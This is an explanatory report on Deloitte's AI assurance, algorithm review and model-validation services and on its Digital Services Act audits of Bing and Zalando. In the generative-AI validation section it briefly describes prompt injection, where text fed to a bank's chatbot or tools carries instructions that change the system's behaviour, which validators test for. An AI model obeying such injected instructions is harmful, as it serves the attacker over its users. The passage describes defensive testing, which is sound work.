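# Deloitte's AI assurance, algorithm audit and AI risk advisory services

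## What is AI assurance, and how did Deloitte come to sell it?

AI assurance is the work of checking an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, so that regulators, customers, investors and company boards have grounds to trust it. The checks may concern accuracy, fairness, security or compliance with a law. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), published by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), traced the idea to accounting. RTAU also found that "audit" was being used for two different activities. One is a review of whether an organisation's records or conduct meet set rules. The other is a bias test, in which researchers feed a system matched inputs, such as two equivalent CVs under different names, and compare the outputs. An "algorithm audit" may therefore not include a formal opinion.

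Deloitte is one of the Big Four accounting networks, alongside PwC, EY and KPMG. It is made up of legally separate national firms that share a brand, and Deloitte (2026) put its size at about 470,000 people in more than 150 countries and territories. A bank in Sydney, for example, hires the Australian firm. Each firm works under its own country's law and decides how to package its services, so one firm's brochure is weak evidence of what another will do. The names of the services also vary, from "AI Assurance" in the UK to "AI Controls and Assurance" in the United States and "Algorithm Assurance Services" on the site for Brunei.

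### The parts of an assurance engagement

"Assurance" has a narrower meaning in accounting than in marketing. In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence about a subject, assesses the subject against set criteria and states a conclusion for other people to rely on. The main international standard for such work outside financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide. The IAASB's framework allows for non-financial subjects such as IT systems, internal processes and an organisation's behaviour. US accountants follow their own profession's standards and call this kind of work attestation.

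A bank might use a model to score loan applicants, and investors who buy the loans want to know whether the model works as the bank describes. The bank is the responsible party, the accounting firm is the practitioner and the investors are the intended users. Under the IAASB's rules, the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party or a user. The bank may be one of the users, but not the only one. It may also hire the practitioner, as the responsible party does in many engagements.

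The subject is the model and how the bank ran it over, say, a year. The criteria are the benchmarks, and for AI they are often the hard part. The IAASB asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague expectations such as "the model is fair". Usable criteria would be that every score came from the approved version of the model, or that approval rates for men and women with the same income and debts stayed within a stated margin of each other. Two reasonable criteria can give different answers about the same subject. The IAASB's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. The bank may write its own criteria, but the practitioner then has to judge whether they are suitable, and the users must be able to see them.

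The practitioner can gather evidence by inspecting documents, watching a control in operation, recalculating scores or questioning staff. The IAASB treats evidence that the practitioner obtains directly as generally more reliable than evidence from inquiry, so recalculating a thousand scores would generally provide more reliable evidence than interviewing the developers. Accountants who lack the skills for this can bring in outside data scientists. The IAASB's (2026) amendments to ISAE 3000 on the use of outside experts apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

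The practitioner gives the conclusion in a written report. If the bank's account of the model is materially wrong, the practitioner qualifies the conclusion or gives an adverse one. If the bank withholds the data needed to judge, the practitioner may have to issue a disclaimer of opinion or withdraw. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, and the practitioner offers no view on whether the process will keep working. If the bank retrains the model every month, an opinion on last year's version can quickly lose much of its value.

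### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and advice

Every engagement carries some risk that the practitioner gives a clean conclusion on something materially wrong. In the loan case, this happens only if the model contains an error, the bank's controls miss it, and the practitioner's tests miss it too. The practitioner directly influences only the tests, mainly by choosing what to test and how much.

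For reasonable assurance, the practitioner assesses where the bank's statement about its loan model could be materially wrong, designs tests in response, and continues until the remaining risk is acceptably low. The report then gives a positive conclusion that, in the practitioner's opinion, the statement is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner looks at the areas where a material error is likely and does less work there, going further only if something looks wrong. The report then gives a negative conclusion that nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. The same size of error counts as material at both levels.

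Advice falls outside this scheme. If the bank's head of risk asks Deloitte to examine the model and suggest repairs, the consultants may test it at least as thoroughly as an auditor would, but they report their findings and recommendations to the bank and give investors no opinion. The IAASB expressly excludes consulting from ISAE 3000.

Deloitte's public material does not always keep to that distinction. Its case study on the UK government's website, *Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models*, describes a review of how robustly a supplier had developed an algorithm and how reliably the algorithm ran. The review informed the work of the client's risk committee. Deloitte says the client "did not require a formal assurance opinion", so in accounting terms the job was an advisory engagement.

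### Roots in financial audit and IT controls

Auditors first encountered algorithms as part of the accounts they audited. A bank's rating of its loans affects how much it sets aside for bad debts, and that figure goes into its financial statements. *Demystifying algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI)*, a guide for auditors published by Deloitte's US firm, gives the example of a bank that grades loans from A to F using the balance, the borrower's income and credit score, and any collateral.

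Deloitte's advice there begins with finding the algorithm, because finance staff may not know which calculations further up the line feed their numbers. Auditors walk through the process with the people who run it and ask what goes in, what comes out, what rules connect the two and whether anyone independently reviews the result. They then look for error in four places:

- the input data, which may be incomplete or wrong;
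- the assumptions, where developers or managers used judgement;
- the method, which may be unsuitable or badly implemented;
- the surrounding IT, where weak control over program changes or user access can spoil a sound calculation.

Some of this work is controls testing, such as checking that nobody can alter the rating program without approval, and some is substantive testing, such as comparing the loan data directly with source records. Both carry over to AI assurance almost unchanged. But a financial audit has a much narrower purpose, which is to determine whether the accounts are materially wrong. A loan model that predicted losses well but treated some applicants unfairly might not concern the auditor.

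Reports on service providers brought the method closer to its present use. When several banks rent the same scoring software, the vendor operates the controls that matter to all of them. One accountant examines the vendor and issues a report that all the banks' auditors can use, so they don't each have to visit. In the United States these are called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, and Deloitte listed them among its areas of expertise when it described its AI services in 2026. They are probably the nearest precedent for a formal opinion on an AI system, since an accountant reports on a technical operation to outsiders who cannot inspect it themselves.

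### Bank model validation and the end of SR 11-7

The techniques for examining the model itself came from banking. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management, the practice of listing, validating and monitoring models whose errors could cause losses. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

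On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC withdrew its own copy of the 2011 text.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three components. For the loan model, a validator would examine the design, assumptions and data (conceptual soundness), compare predicted defaults with actual defaults (outcomes analysis), and watch for decline as borrowers and markets change (ongoing monitoring). The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get the model changed. That last condition separates validation from an assurance engagement, because a validator works within the bank's own risk management and pushes for corrections, while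 an assurance practitioner stands outside and reports to third parties. The agencies do accept validation of vendors' models by either internal or outside parties, which leaves room for firms like Deloitte.

The replacement puts less pressure on banks to buy such help. In the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC says it expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and states that failure to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act when poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies also excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), so the guidance still covers a loan scorer built on regression or decision trees but not a language model that reads application files and drafts credit decisions.

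For those newer systems the OCC issued a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. The title is the term the agency adopted for AI after an executive order. OCC (2026) tells examiners that risk may depend more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. One of the framework's six pillars, "Assurance", covers evidence that controls continue to work, including testing, documentation and internal audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reads the framework as setting no supervisory expectations for banks. Both texts give a bank reasons to examine its AI, but neither requires it to buy an outside opinion.

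### From algorithmic risk to "AI assurance"

Deloitte's early writing on the subject started from bank validation. *Managing algorithmic risks*, a paper from the US firm, covers events around the 2016 US elections, so it dates from late 2016 at the earliest. Deloitte sorted the risks by where they arise (input data, design or the use of outputs) and by cause (human bias, technical flaws, misuse and security failures). It described SR 11-7 as widely accepted in finance but of limited use for deep learning, and found no accepted cross-industry standard for many machine-learning systems. This finding was also a sales argument, since it left a gap for advisers to fill. Deloitte also argued that periodic checks would not be enough and that companies needed continuous monitoring, perhaps by other algorithms, which an assurance report on a past period does not provide.

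By December 2017, Deloitte staff had written a Wall Street Journal piece telling boards that they needed to oversee algorithms and suggesting questions for directors to ask. *Proliferation of Algorithms Adds to Boards' Risk Oversight Responsibilities* (2017), published by the Mutual Fund Directors Forum, a US body for fund directors, summarises the piece.

The Australian firm was selling a service at about the same time or soon after. Deloitte's *Assurance over machine learning and algorithms* is undated but cites press reports from September and October 2017. It describes four anonymous cases. For a bank, Deloitte reviewed the algorithm that sorted home loans into owner-occupier and investor loans, and found that its logic departed from the bank's own method. For an energy or resources company, it checked a depreciation calculation, and for a health services provider, it compared every automatically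 billed transaction with the contracts. The fourth client, a health insurance comparison service, had a recommendation engine with a built-in bias that contradicted the service's promise of independent advice. Three of the four cases are recognisably audit work, because Deloitte compared a calculation with the rule it should follow. Deloitte gives no level of assurance or formal conclusion for any of the four.

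A later Australian page, Deloitte's *Algorithm Assurance*, refers to the EU's AI rules as a proposal, so it dates from between April 2021, when the European Commission published them, and 2024, when they were adopted. By then the service had expanded to cover identifying, classifying, assessing, enhancing and monitoring algorithms. Enhancing a client's algorithm is advisory work, even though the service is called assurance. The page also introduces the Deloitte AI Institute, a network for sharing knowledge about AI, but does not give its founding date.

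In Britain, Deloitte's AI assurance practice grew out of financial services. According to his Deloitte staff profile, Mark Cankett, a partner, led the development of the firm's assurance work on algorithms and AI. He specialises in algorithmic trading, where the work includes improving clients' controls and validating their systems. The profile does not give a start date for the practice. There is less evidence about how the Dutch practice began. An article from Informa Connect, an events and training business, quotes Stefan van Duin and Roald Waaijer of Deloitte on public anxiety about opaque models and presents GlassBox, a Deloitte tool for explaining them. GlassBox is not an assurance service, and the article does not establish when the Dutch firm began to offer one.

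The change of label is equally hard to date. A speaker biography for The AI Summit London lists Cankett as global lead for "Algorithm & AI Assurance", while the Deloitte profile puts AI assurance first and adds internet regulation, which includes compliance audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The UK firm now uses *AI Assurance* as the heading for a service that covers governance, legal compliance and technical robustness as well as the older checks on algorithm controls. The US firm adopted similar wording for the expanded services it announced in August 2026, which it ties to Deloitte's in-house Trustworthy AI framework.

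## What does Deloitte do in each of these services?

The "AI Controls and Assurance" services that the US firm announced on 12 August 2026 combine advice with assurance. Deloitte (2026) offers to set up governance frameworks, assess AI risks, validate models and redesign controls, particularly where AI affects a client's financial reporting. It also offers to strengthen clients' internal audit teams and to help technology companies build controls into their AI products. Nearly all of this work is meant for the client, except third-party reporting, in which an accountant examines a company's controls for the benefit of its customers. Deloitte claims expertise in "SOC reports and certifications" but does not specify which of these it issues for AI systems.

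Deloitte says it developed the services in line with its Trustworthy AI framework, which dates from August 2020. The diagram in Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI* names six dimensions. AI should be:

- fair and impartial;
- transparent and explainable;
- responsible and accountable;
- robust and reliable;
- safe and secure;
- respectful of privacy.

These topics are too general to serve as criteria for a formal opinion. When Deloitte introduced the framework, it told companies to decide for themselves what counts as fair. If a company reports that Deloitte reviewed its AI under this framework, readers learn which topics the review covered but not what standard the AI met.

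### Model risk management

Banks are the main buyers of this service. Deloitte's *Model Risk Management Services* describes two groups of customers inside a bank. Deloitte helps front-line business units develop models, and it independently validates models or supplies monitoring software for the risk staff who oversee those units.

The work starts with an inventory, a central list of the bank's models that records details such as each model's stage of use and validation results. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025), which covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, found an average of 58 models at small banks and 365 at large ones, excluding the largest outliers. Six large banks each had more than 1,000. These numbers depend on what a bank counts as a model. According to the OCC, the definition US regulators adopted in April 2026 excludes simple spreadsheet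 arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that follows it closely could leave a crude but influential scoring rule off the list.

The bank then tiers its models, ranking them by risk so that it can examine the riskiest ones more often and more thoroughly. Most of the surveyed banks that use AI put it in the same tiers as their other models.

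Validation then tests the individual model. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) recommends beginning with the model's business purpose and the ways it could fail, and then *Model Validation Practice in Banking* proposes turning those failures into measures with a threshold of acceptable risk. For a model that scores loan applicants, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The validator establishes what the bank uses the scores for and what a bad score would cost. The bank might decide, for example, that actual defaults in any risk band may exceed the prediction by no more than one percentage point.
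2. The validator checks conceptual soundness, including whether the data resemble the people who now apply.
3. In the outcomes analysis, the model fails if it predicted that 2% of a band would default and 5% did.
4. The validator looks for the cause, which might be a coding error or a change in the type of borrower, and estimates the losses.
5. After the bank has corrected the model or restricted its use, ongoing monitoring shows whether the problem returns.

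The bank receives the findings, and the model's owner is responsible for getting them resolved. Management can rely on the work, and supervisors may consider it, but investors and borrowers receive no opinion. Deloitte classifies validation as advisory in a US description of its model risk services.

Validations can also be out of date. The surveyed banks validate 39% of their models every year and 35% every two or three years. They validate the rest every five years, only once or never. Monitoring is supposed to catch problems between validations, but the model's owner or developer usually does it, so people are often checking models they built themselves.

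AI has made this harder. Two-thirds of the banks use AI or machine learning, but only 29% of those consider their risk framework fully adequate for it. Three-quarters of banks assign less than 5% of their validation staff to AI models. Deloitte has a commercial interest in these gaps because it sells staff and software to fill them. Deloitte's *FS Model Platform* (2025) describes how a large UK bank used a Deloitte product to comply with SS1/23, the Bank of England's principles for model risk management.

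Generative AI does not fit the five steps well, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and there may be no single correct answer to compare with. Deloitte's *Generative AI Model Validation* identifies further problems with test data, copyright, privacy and running costs, and recommends combining measurements with human judgement. *Beyond Accuracy* draws on Deloitte's work for an unnamed global financial institution, where the systems included a coding assistant, a due diligence tool, an email sorter and a banking chatbot. Deloitte reports that systems that seemed to perform well could still have serious weaknesses, including prompt injection, in which text fed to the system contains instructions that change its behaviour. An accuracy test on ordinary emails would not reveal this, so the validator has to try the attack. Deloitte calls this broader testing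 "behavioural assurance", but it is still validation when a bank commissions it for internal use.

### AI governance reviews and ISO/IEC 42001

A governance review examines how an organisation manages its AI as a whole. Senior management or the board would normally commission it. *Navigating AI Assurance*, from Deloitte's UK firm, sets out five areas to cover: governance, data management, model development, evaluation before launch, and operation. Deloitte presents this as a roadmap for the client, and the suggested first steps are basic, such as forming a committee, agreeing on what counts as AI and listing the systems in use. The client receives an assessment of its gaps and a plan for closing them, but outsiders get no formal conclusion to rely on.

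A company can do well in a governance review and still have a bad model. In *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), published by the UK accountancy body ICAEW, Deloitte's Mark Cankett lists the questions that AI assurance should help to answer. A governance review can address whether the controls suit the risks and whether the documentation is sufficient. Someone has to test the system to learn whether it works as intended, or whether its data represent the people it affects.

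Many governance reviews now refer to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI, including how it assesses risks, responds to incidents and oversees outside suppliers. Deloitte's UK firm helps clients prepare for certification. A certification body issues the certificate, and a national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.

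The two jobs are separate because the rules require it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems and supplements an older, general standard for certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of the requirements. Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not perform a client's internal audits, even if they call the work an "inspection" or "assessment". They may teach public courses and point out room for improvement during an audit, as long as they do not recommend specific solutions.

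Under the general standard, no part of a certifier's legal entity may sell management-system consultancy to anyone, so a Deloitte firm that prepares clients for certification could not also be a certifier. A separate Deloitte company might be able to act as one, but consultancy by a related organisation counts as a significant threat to impartiality. The recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years after the consultancy ends before certifying the client.

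Deloitte's descriptions of its AI services do not appear to name any Deloitte firm accredited to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anyone offered a certificate would need to check the accreditation bodies' registers to confirm that the issuer is accredited. Other companies hold this accreditation. DEKRA (2025), a testing and certification company, announced in November 2025 that the US body ANAB had accredited it. Later that month, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported that the UK and Dutch bodies had both accredited the British Standards Institution.

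Even an accredited certificate covers only the organisation's management system and not the individual AI systems it runs. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for auditors, criticises ISO/IEC 42006 for this narrow scope and for not aligning with ISAE 3000 and SOC 2, which accountants use for their own reports.

### Algorithm reviews

An algorithm review examines one system. The organisation that runs the system, or one considering buying or relying on it, can commission the review. Deloitte's national firms describe the work differently. In *Algorithmic assurance*, the Canadian firm offers to examine the underlying code for hidden risks. The Maltese firm divides flaws into technical errors, misuse and security failures, and its example of misuse is drivers trusting a driver-assistance system too much. Reading the code might reveal a bug in a trading program,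 but to find that kind of misuse a reviewer has to study how people use the system.

The most detailed account of a review is the case study that Deloitte wrote for the UK government's website. A company wanted to develop financial products with an outside supplier and market them to its own customers. The supplier had built a machine-learning model for predictive analytics, and the company's risk committee wanted to know more about it before approving the partnership. The committee hired Deloitte to examine three areas:

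- the data, including their sources and quality and the supplier's use of public information;
- the way the supplier had developed the model;
- the model's operation and the production of its outputs.

Deloitte also considered whether the supplier could explain the outputs in terms of the inputs, and whether its staff, processes and systems were suitable. No regulation or standard applied to the supplier, so Deloitte used its own procedures and compared the supplier's processes with good industry practice. It chose a format called "Review and Recommend", which involves no formal opinion. The results went into the client's approval process for new products, where the risk committee could use them in its decision. The supplier's other customers could not treat them as assurance.

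The supplier gave Deloitte full access to its documents and assigned someone to explain its processes. But it had documented its controls poorly and did not understand what records an assurance engagement needs. If a supplier says that a manager approves every change to a model but keeps no record of the approvals, a reviewer cannot confirm that the control worked in the past and has to rely more on what staff say. Deloitte might have found it hard to give a formal opinion even if the client had wanted one.

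Deloitte does not disclose how accurate the model was, what it recommended or whether the partnership went ahead. The case study is useful evidence of how Deloitte carries out a review, but readers cannot use it to judge the model.

Deloitte also wrote the accounts of the Australian firm's four early cases, which are much shorter. It does not say how many home loans the flaw in the bank's algorithm affected. For the energy or resources company, it found that the depreciation calculation followed the finance team's method, and it worked out how several years of changes to the algorithm had affected profit and loss. In the billing case, checking every transaction removed the risk that a sample would miss the errors.

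The biased recommendation engine at the health insurance comparison service has the clearest implications for the public, because people may have chosen insurance based on its supposedly independent advice. Deloitte does not say which policies the engine favoured or how strongly, or whether the client fixed it and told its customers.

### SOC reports and other attestation

In third-party attestation, a supplier commissions a report that is read mainly by its customers. For example, a company that rents loan-scoring software to banks might commission a SOC report. Deloitte's *IT and specialized assurance services* lists the users as the supplier's management, its customers and their auditors. The customer remains responsible for the process it has outsourced, so a bank cannot answer a complaint about its lending by pointing to its supplier's report.

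The two main reports are SOC 1, which covers controls that could affect customers' financial statements, and SOC 2, which covers security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Either report can cover only the design of the controls on a single date (Type 1) or also whether they worked over a period (Type 2). A Type 2 report is more useful to a bank that depends on a scoring service every day. Deloitte's *Third-party Assurance* also lists work under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and HITRUST, a security framework that began in healthcare.

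Customers may learn little about a company's AI from a favourable SOC report. BDO, a rival accounting network, points out in *From AI innovation to AI Assurance* that SOC 2 and similar frameworks were not designed for AI-driven decisions. The scoring company could prove that it encrypts customer data and lets only authorised staff change the software, while its model wrongly rejects thousands of applicants. BDO suggests that suppliers extend their existing controls to cover AI. For an extended report, the accountant might, for instance, test whether someone approved each retrained version of the model. Customers therefore need to check which controls the accountant examined.

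It is unclear how often Deloitte's US firm gives formal opinions on AI. Deloitte's *Emerging Assurance* lists both attestation and "readiness" services for AI and other new technologies, but it mainly describes the readiness work, which prepares a client for a later examination and does not replace it. CPA Practice Advisor's *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia* likewise describes the AI Assurance service as assessment and advice for organisations preparing for independent evaluations. Formal opinions are easier to find where the law requires them, as with Deloitte's audits of Bing and Zalando under the EU's Digital Services Act.

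## What have Deloitte's published reviews tested and found?

The fullest public record of Deloitte's work on automated systems comes from audit reports published under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online services to publish their auditors' reports. Deloitte audited three of these services in the first round, in 2024: Microsoft's search engine Bing, the professional network LinkedIn and the fashion retailer Zalando. Unlike Deloitte's own case studies, the reports describe each test and include the failures.

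### How a DSA audit works

Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each obligation that applies to the service, such as publishing clear terms or keeping a public archive of advertisements. If there is too little evidence to reach a conclusion, the auditor issues a disclaimer. Where an opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the company responds in an "audit implementation report".

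Under the European Commission's regulation on these audits, a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the 2025 round, and 19 of them had a negative overall opinion. But only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% the year before. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to how well a service complied.

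The DSA leaves many of its terms undefined, so the audited company supplies benchmarks for them. Microsoft counted its summary of Bing's terms as "concise" because it had 88% fewer words than the full agreement. Microsoft allowed itself 15 days to answer researchers' requests for data "without undue delay". It considered its compliance staff independent of Bing's operations if the two groups reported to different corporate vice presidents. Deloitte chose the tests, set the thresholds for material errors and wrote the conclusions.

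### Bing in 2024

Deloitte's US firm examined Bing's compliance from 25 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, seeking reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000 and the US attestation standards. It gave a positive conclusion on 27 of the 35 requirements that applied, a negative conclusion on three and a disclaimer on five. Ten of the positive conclusions came with comments, mostly because Bing had met the requirement but had no formal control to ensure it would keep doing so.

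Many of the plain positive conclusions concern simple matters, such as whether Bing had a contact point for regulators and published its terms in all 24 official EU languages. Deloitte could check these mostly by reading web pages and Microsoft's records of its yearly reviews.

Deloitte came closest to testing an algorithm when it checked Bing's recommender systems, which select content to suggest to users. The DSA requires each system to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Deloitte read the relevant code logic, tried the opt-out switches on each system that Bing had identified, and reviewed Bing's list of possible profiling-based systems to see whether it was complete.

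Deloitte reached a negative conclusion. One of the three profiling-based systems had no opt-out for EU users until 31 May 2024, the last day of the period. Bing had discovered this fault itself. Deloitte also found that Bing could not demonstrate that the switches on all three systems had worked throughout the period, and that it had no formal control for keeping its list of recommender systems complete. The tests could establish whether users could opt out of profiling, but were not designed to measure what the systems recommended or whether the recommendations did harm.

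The other two negative conclusions concern Bing's public advertising archive. Deloitte took a sample of advertisements shown in the EU and looked each one up in the archive. The archive did not name who had paid for an advertisement when it was someone other than the advertiser. Bing also had no formal process for keeping users' personal data out of the archive or ensuring that advertisements stayed there for the required year.

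Deloitte worked mainly from documents when it reviewed how Bing handled systemic risk. The DSA requires Bing to assess and reduce dangers such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Deloitte checked that Bing's assessment covered the types of risk listed in the law, recalculated the risk rankings and confirmed that Bing had matched its countermeasures to the categories in the DSA. It also checked that the ratings supported a reduction in risk after the countermeasures. The recalculation would not necessarily have revealed a danger that Bing had underestimated at the start.

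Deloitte went somewhat further on a separate requirement, that Bing enforce its terms fairly. It examined a sample of countermeasures, including some related to algorithmic moderation, and a sample of concerns users had raised. Deloitte gave positive conclusions with comments on all four requirements for risk assessment and mitigation. One comment was that Bing had not linked its countermeasures to formal, measurable controls.

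The five disclaimers leave larger gaps. Two concern user numbers, one concerns advertisements Bing had removed, and another concerns Bing's reporting on content moderation it did on its own initiative. The fifth, and the most relevant to AI, concerns the requirement that Bing report how it uses automated moderation, with indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Deloitte reached no conclusion on this requirement because Bing lacked sufficient formal controls over the report and the systems behind it, and those systems were too complex to check another way. Microsoft's management maintained that Bing had complied with all five requirements but accepted that it could not supply enough evidence.

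Deloitte also wrote that its examination covered only certain aspects of Bing's algorithmic systems and that it gave no opinion or other assurance on their "design, operation, and monitoring". Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, a DSA Observatory article, found similar statements in Deloitte's LinkedIn report and in audits by EY and KPMG. EY's text for YouTube is almost word for word the same as Deloitte's for Bing, so the disclaimer looks like standard wording rather than a response to something Deloitte found at Microsoft.

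### Zalando and the 2025 round

Deloitte's German firm issued its second report on Zalando in August 2025, covering May 2024 to April 2025. The DSA places more obligations on marketplaces than on search engines, including rules on handling complaints and checking traders. Zalando considers the DSA to cover only its partner business, in which other companies sell through its site.

| | Bing, 2024 | Zalando, 2025 |
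|---|---|---|
| Requirements with a result | 35 | 94 |
| Positive | 27, of which 10 with comments | 71, of which 2 with comments |
| Negative | 3 | 4 |
| Disclaimer | 5 | 19 |
| Reason for the disclaimers | Insufficient evidence | No relevant event in the period |
| Opinion on algorithms | None | Only on aspects relevant to the DSA requirements |

Deloitte's disclaimers for Bing and Zalando are not comparable because it gave them for different reasons. At Bing, Deloitte lacked the evidence to judge something that had happened. At Zalando, it gave a disclaimer when the situation covered by a rule had not arisen, and in most of those cases it found procedures that would generally be suitable if the situation arose. KPMG attributes Zalando's disclaimers to insufficient evidence, but Deloitte's own explanation is more specific.

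Deloitte reached four negative conclusions about Zalando, all for partial compliance. They concerned Zalando's transparency reporting and its handling of notices about illegal content. Zalando had tracked these notices in fragmented spreadsheets, which it replaced with a central ticketing system in July 2025. The audit period had ended by then, so Deloitte left the new system to be assessed in the next audit. Deloitte also found that Zalando had carried out the previous audit's recommendations or was still working on them.

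Deloitte tested the outputs and records directly because it could not rely on Zalando's controls having worked. It could find no second source to compare some of the data with, so it could not get reasonable assurance that nothing was missing.

The Zalando report has a narrower exclusion for algorithms than the Bing report. As with Bing, Deloitte gave no general opinion on the algorithms, but its assurance for Zalando covered the aspects relevant to the DSA requirements. For instance, if a rule requires Zalando to explain the main factors behind its recommendations, the conclusion covers that part of the system. A different national Deloitte firm wrote this report a year later, so the change may reflect German practice rather than a new policy across Deloitte.

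KPMG lists Stripchat, Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram as the only services in its 2025 sample without a negative overall opinion, so Bing and LinkedIn, which were also in the sample, must both have received one. No service received a negative conclusion on recommender systems, so Deloitte did not repeat its 2024 finding against Bing. Deloitte had relied on controls alone when testing Bing's recommenders in 2024, but no auditor in the sample did so in 2025.

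The audit conclusions on Bing's user numbers also improved. In 2024 Deloitte could not reach a conclusion on either of the two requirements about them, but in 2025 every service in KPMG's sample received a positive conclusion on both, in a few cases with comments. LinkedIn's 2024 results are less clear, but it must have received at least one negative conclusion, because KPMG found that Wikipedia was the only service without any that year.

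Deloitte has also examined LinkedIn under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act. Its *Independent Accountant's Report* covers LinkedIn management's claim about its description of the techniques the company uses to profile consumers. This kind of examination tests the description, so a company could pass by accurately describing intrusive profiling.

### What a clean sample can prove

Deloitte rarely checks every item. For Bing, it says it based sample sizes on the number of items, the risk that a control would fail and the failure rate it could tolerate. Its descriptions of individual tests do not give the sizes, so the numbers below are illustrative and not Deloitte's.

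Suppose an auditor picks 59 moderation decisions at random from several million and finds no faults. If 5% of all the decisions were faulty, the chance of drawing 59 good ones would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. Since this is less than 5%, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate across all the decisions is below 5%.

If the real failure rate is 1%, the auditor has about a 55% chance (0.99^59) of finding no failures in a sample of 59 items. On a service that makes ten million decisions a year, that rate means 100,000 faulty decisions. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need a sample of 299 items with no failures.

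A small sample can also easily miss faults that affect only some users. If the 59 decisions were spread evenly across the EU's 24 official languages, each language would have only two or three, far too few to show that a moderation tool performed badly in Maltese, for example.

The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from. Deloitte did not have one when it examined Bing's user numbers. The numbers depended on automated data-processing jobs, and the monitoring systems had not kept records of failed jobs for the whole period. A larger sample would not have solved this problem, and the missing records were one of Deloitte's reasons for disclaiming an opinion on the numbers.

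### Did the auditors look closely enough?

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors handled the same rules in the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The rules covered recommender systems, the profiling of minors for advertising, and advertising based on sensitive data. The study found that the auditors' approaches and results were inconsistent, and that they lacked methods to assess complex algorithmic behaviour.

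Deloitte audited none of the four platforms, so the study is not direct evidence about its work. But Solarova and colleagues attribute the weakness to the evidence-gathering techniques that the firms took from financial auditing, and Deloitte used the same techniques at Bing. These techniques suit a payment approval process that stays the same until someone changes it, but a recommender responds to each user and can behave differently from day to day.

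The study proposes adding what it calls algorithmic auditing, in which auditors simulate users and analyse how the system responds. For Bing, an auditor could create accounts with different search histories, turn profiling off and check whether the accounts' recommendations still reflected those histories. This would test the effect of the opt-out, whereas reading the code and trying the switch mainly tests whether the switch exists and responds. However, the study cites evidence that small design choices, such as how long a simulated user stays on the site, can change the result.

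Holznagel makes a broader criticism of the first audits, drawing mainly on EY's work for Facebook and YouTube. He objects that auditors skipped obligations that the European Commission was investigating, did little hands-on testing, reviewed the procedure for assessing risks more than the risks themselves, and avoided judging recommender systems. The first objection does not apply to Deloitte's Bing report, where the disclaimers resulted from weak records and controls. The other three largely apply, although Deloitte did test the opt-out switches.

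Holznagel's most serious objection is that the auditors would not interpret the law. Facebook offered a feed without profiling, but campaigners complained that the setting did not last. EY did not raise this as a problem, and Holznagel thinks that is because it had never worked out what a genuine choice would require. In its description of the Bing test, Deloitte says it checked that the switches worked as expected, but does not mention whether a user's choice lasted.

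The auditors answer that the law and the platforms' own benchmarks set the scope of their work. Deloitte lists interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where needed among Microsoft's responsibilities, and EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. The Commission's regulation partly supports this position. It allows audit criteria to draw on the company's benchmarks, and it requires tests of algorithms only where the auditor still has reasonable doubts. Holznagel replies that this is a minimum, and that an auditor who accepts the company's reading of the law is checking compliance with that reading instead of with the law.

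His argument is the stronger one where a benchmark is weak. Microsoft's terms for Bing have to be clear to users, and its benchmark for clarity was whether its own management judged that reasonable users could understand them. FTI Consulting, which audited X, applied readability tests to X's terms. Both approaches involve judgement, but an outsider can repeat a readability test and dispute the result.

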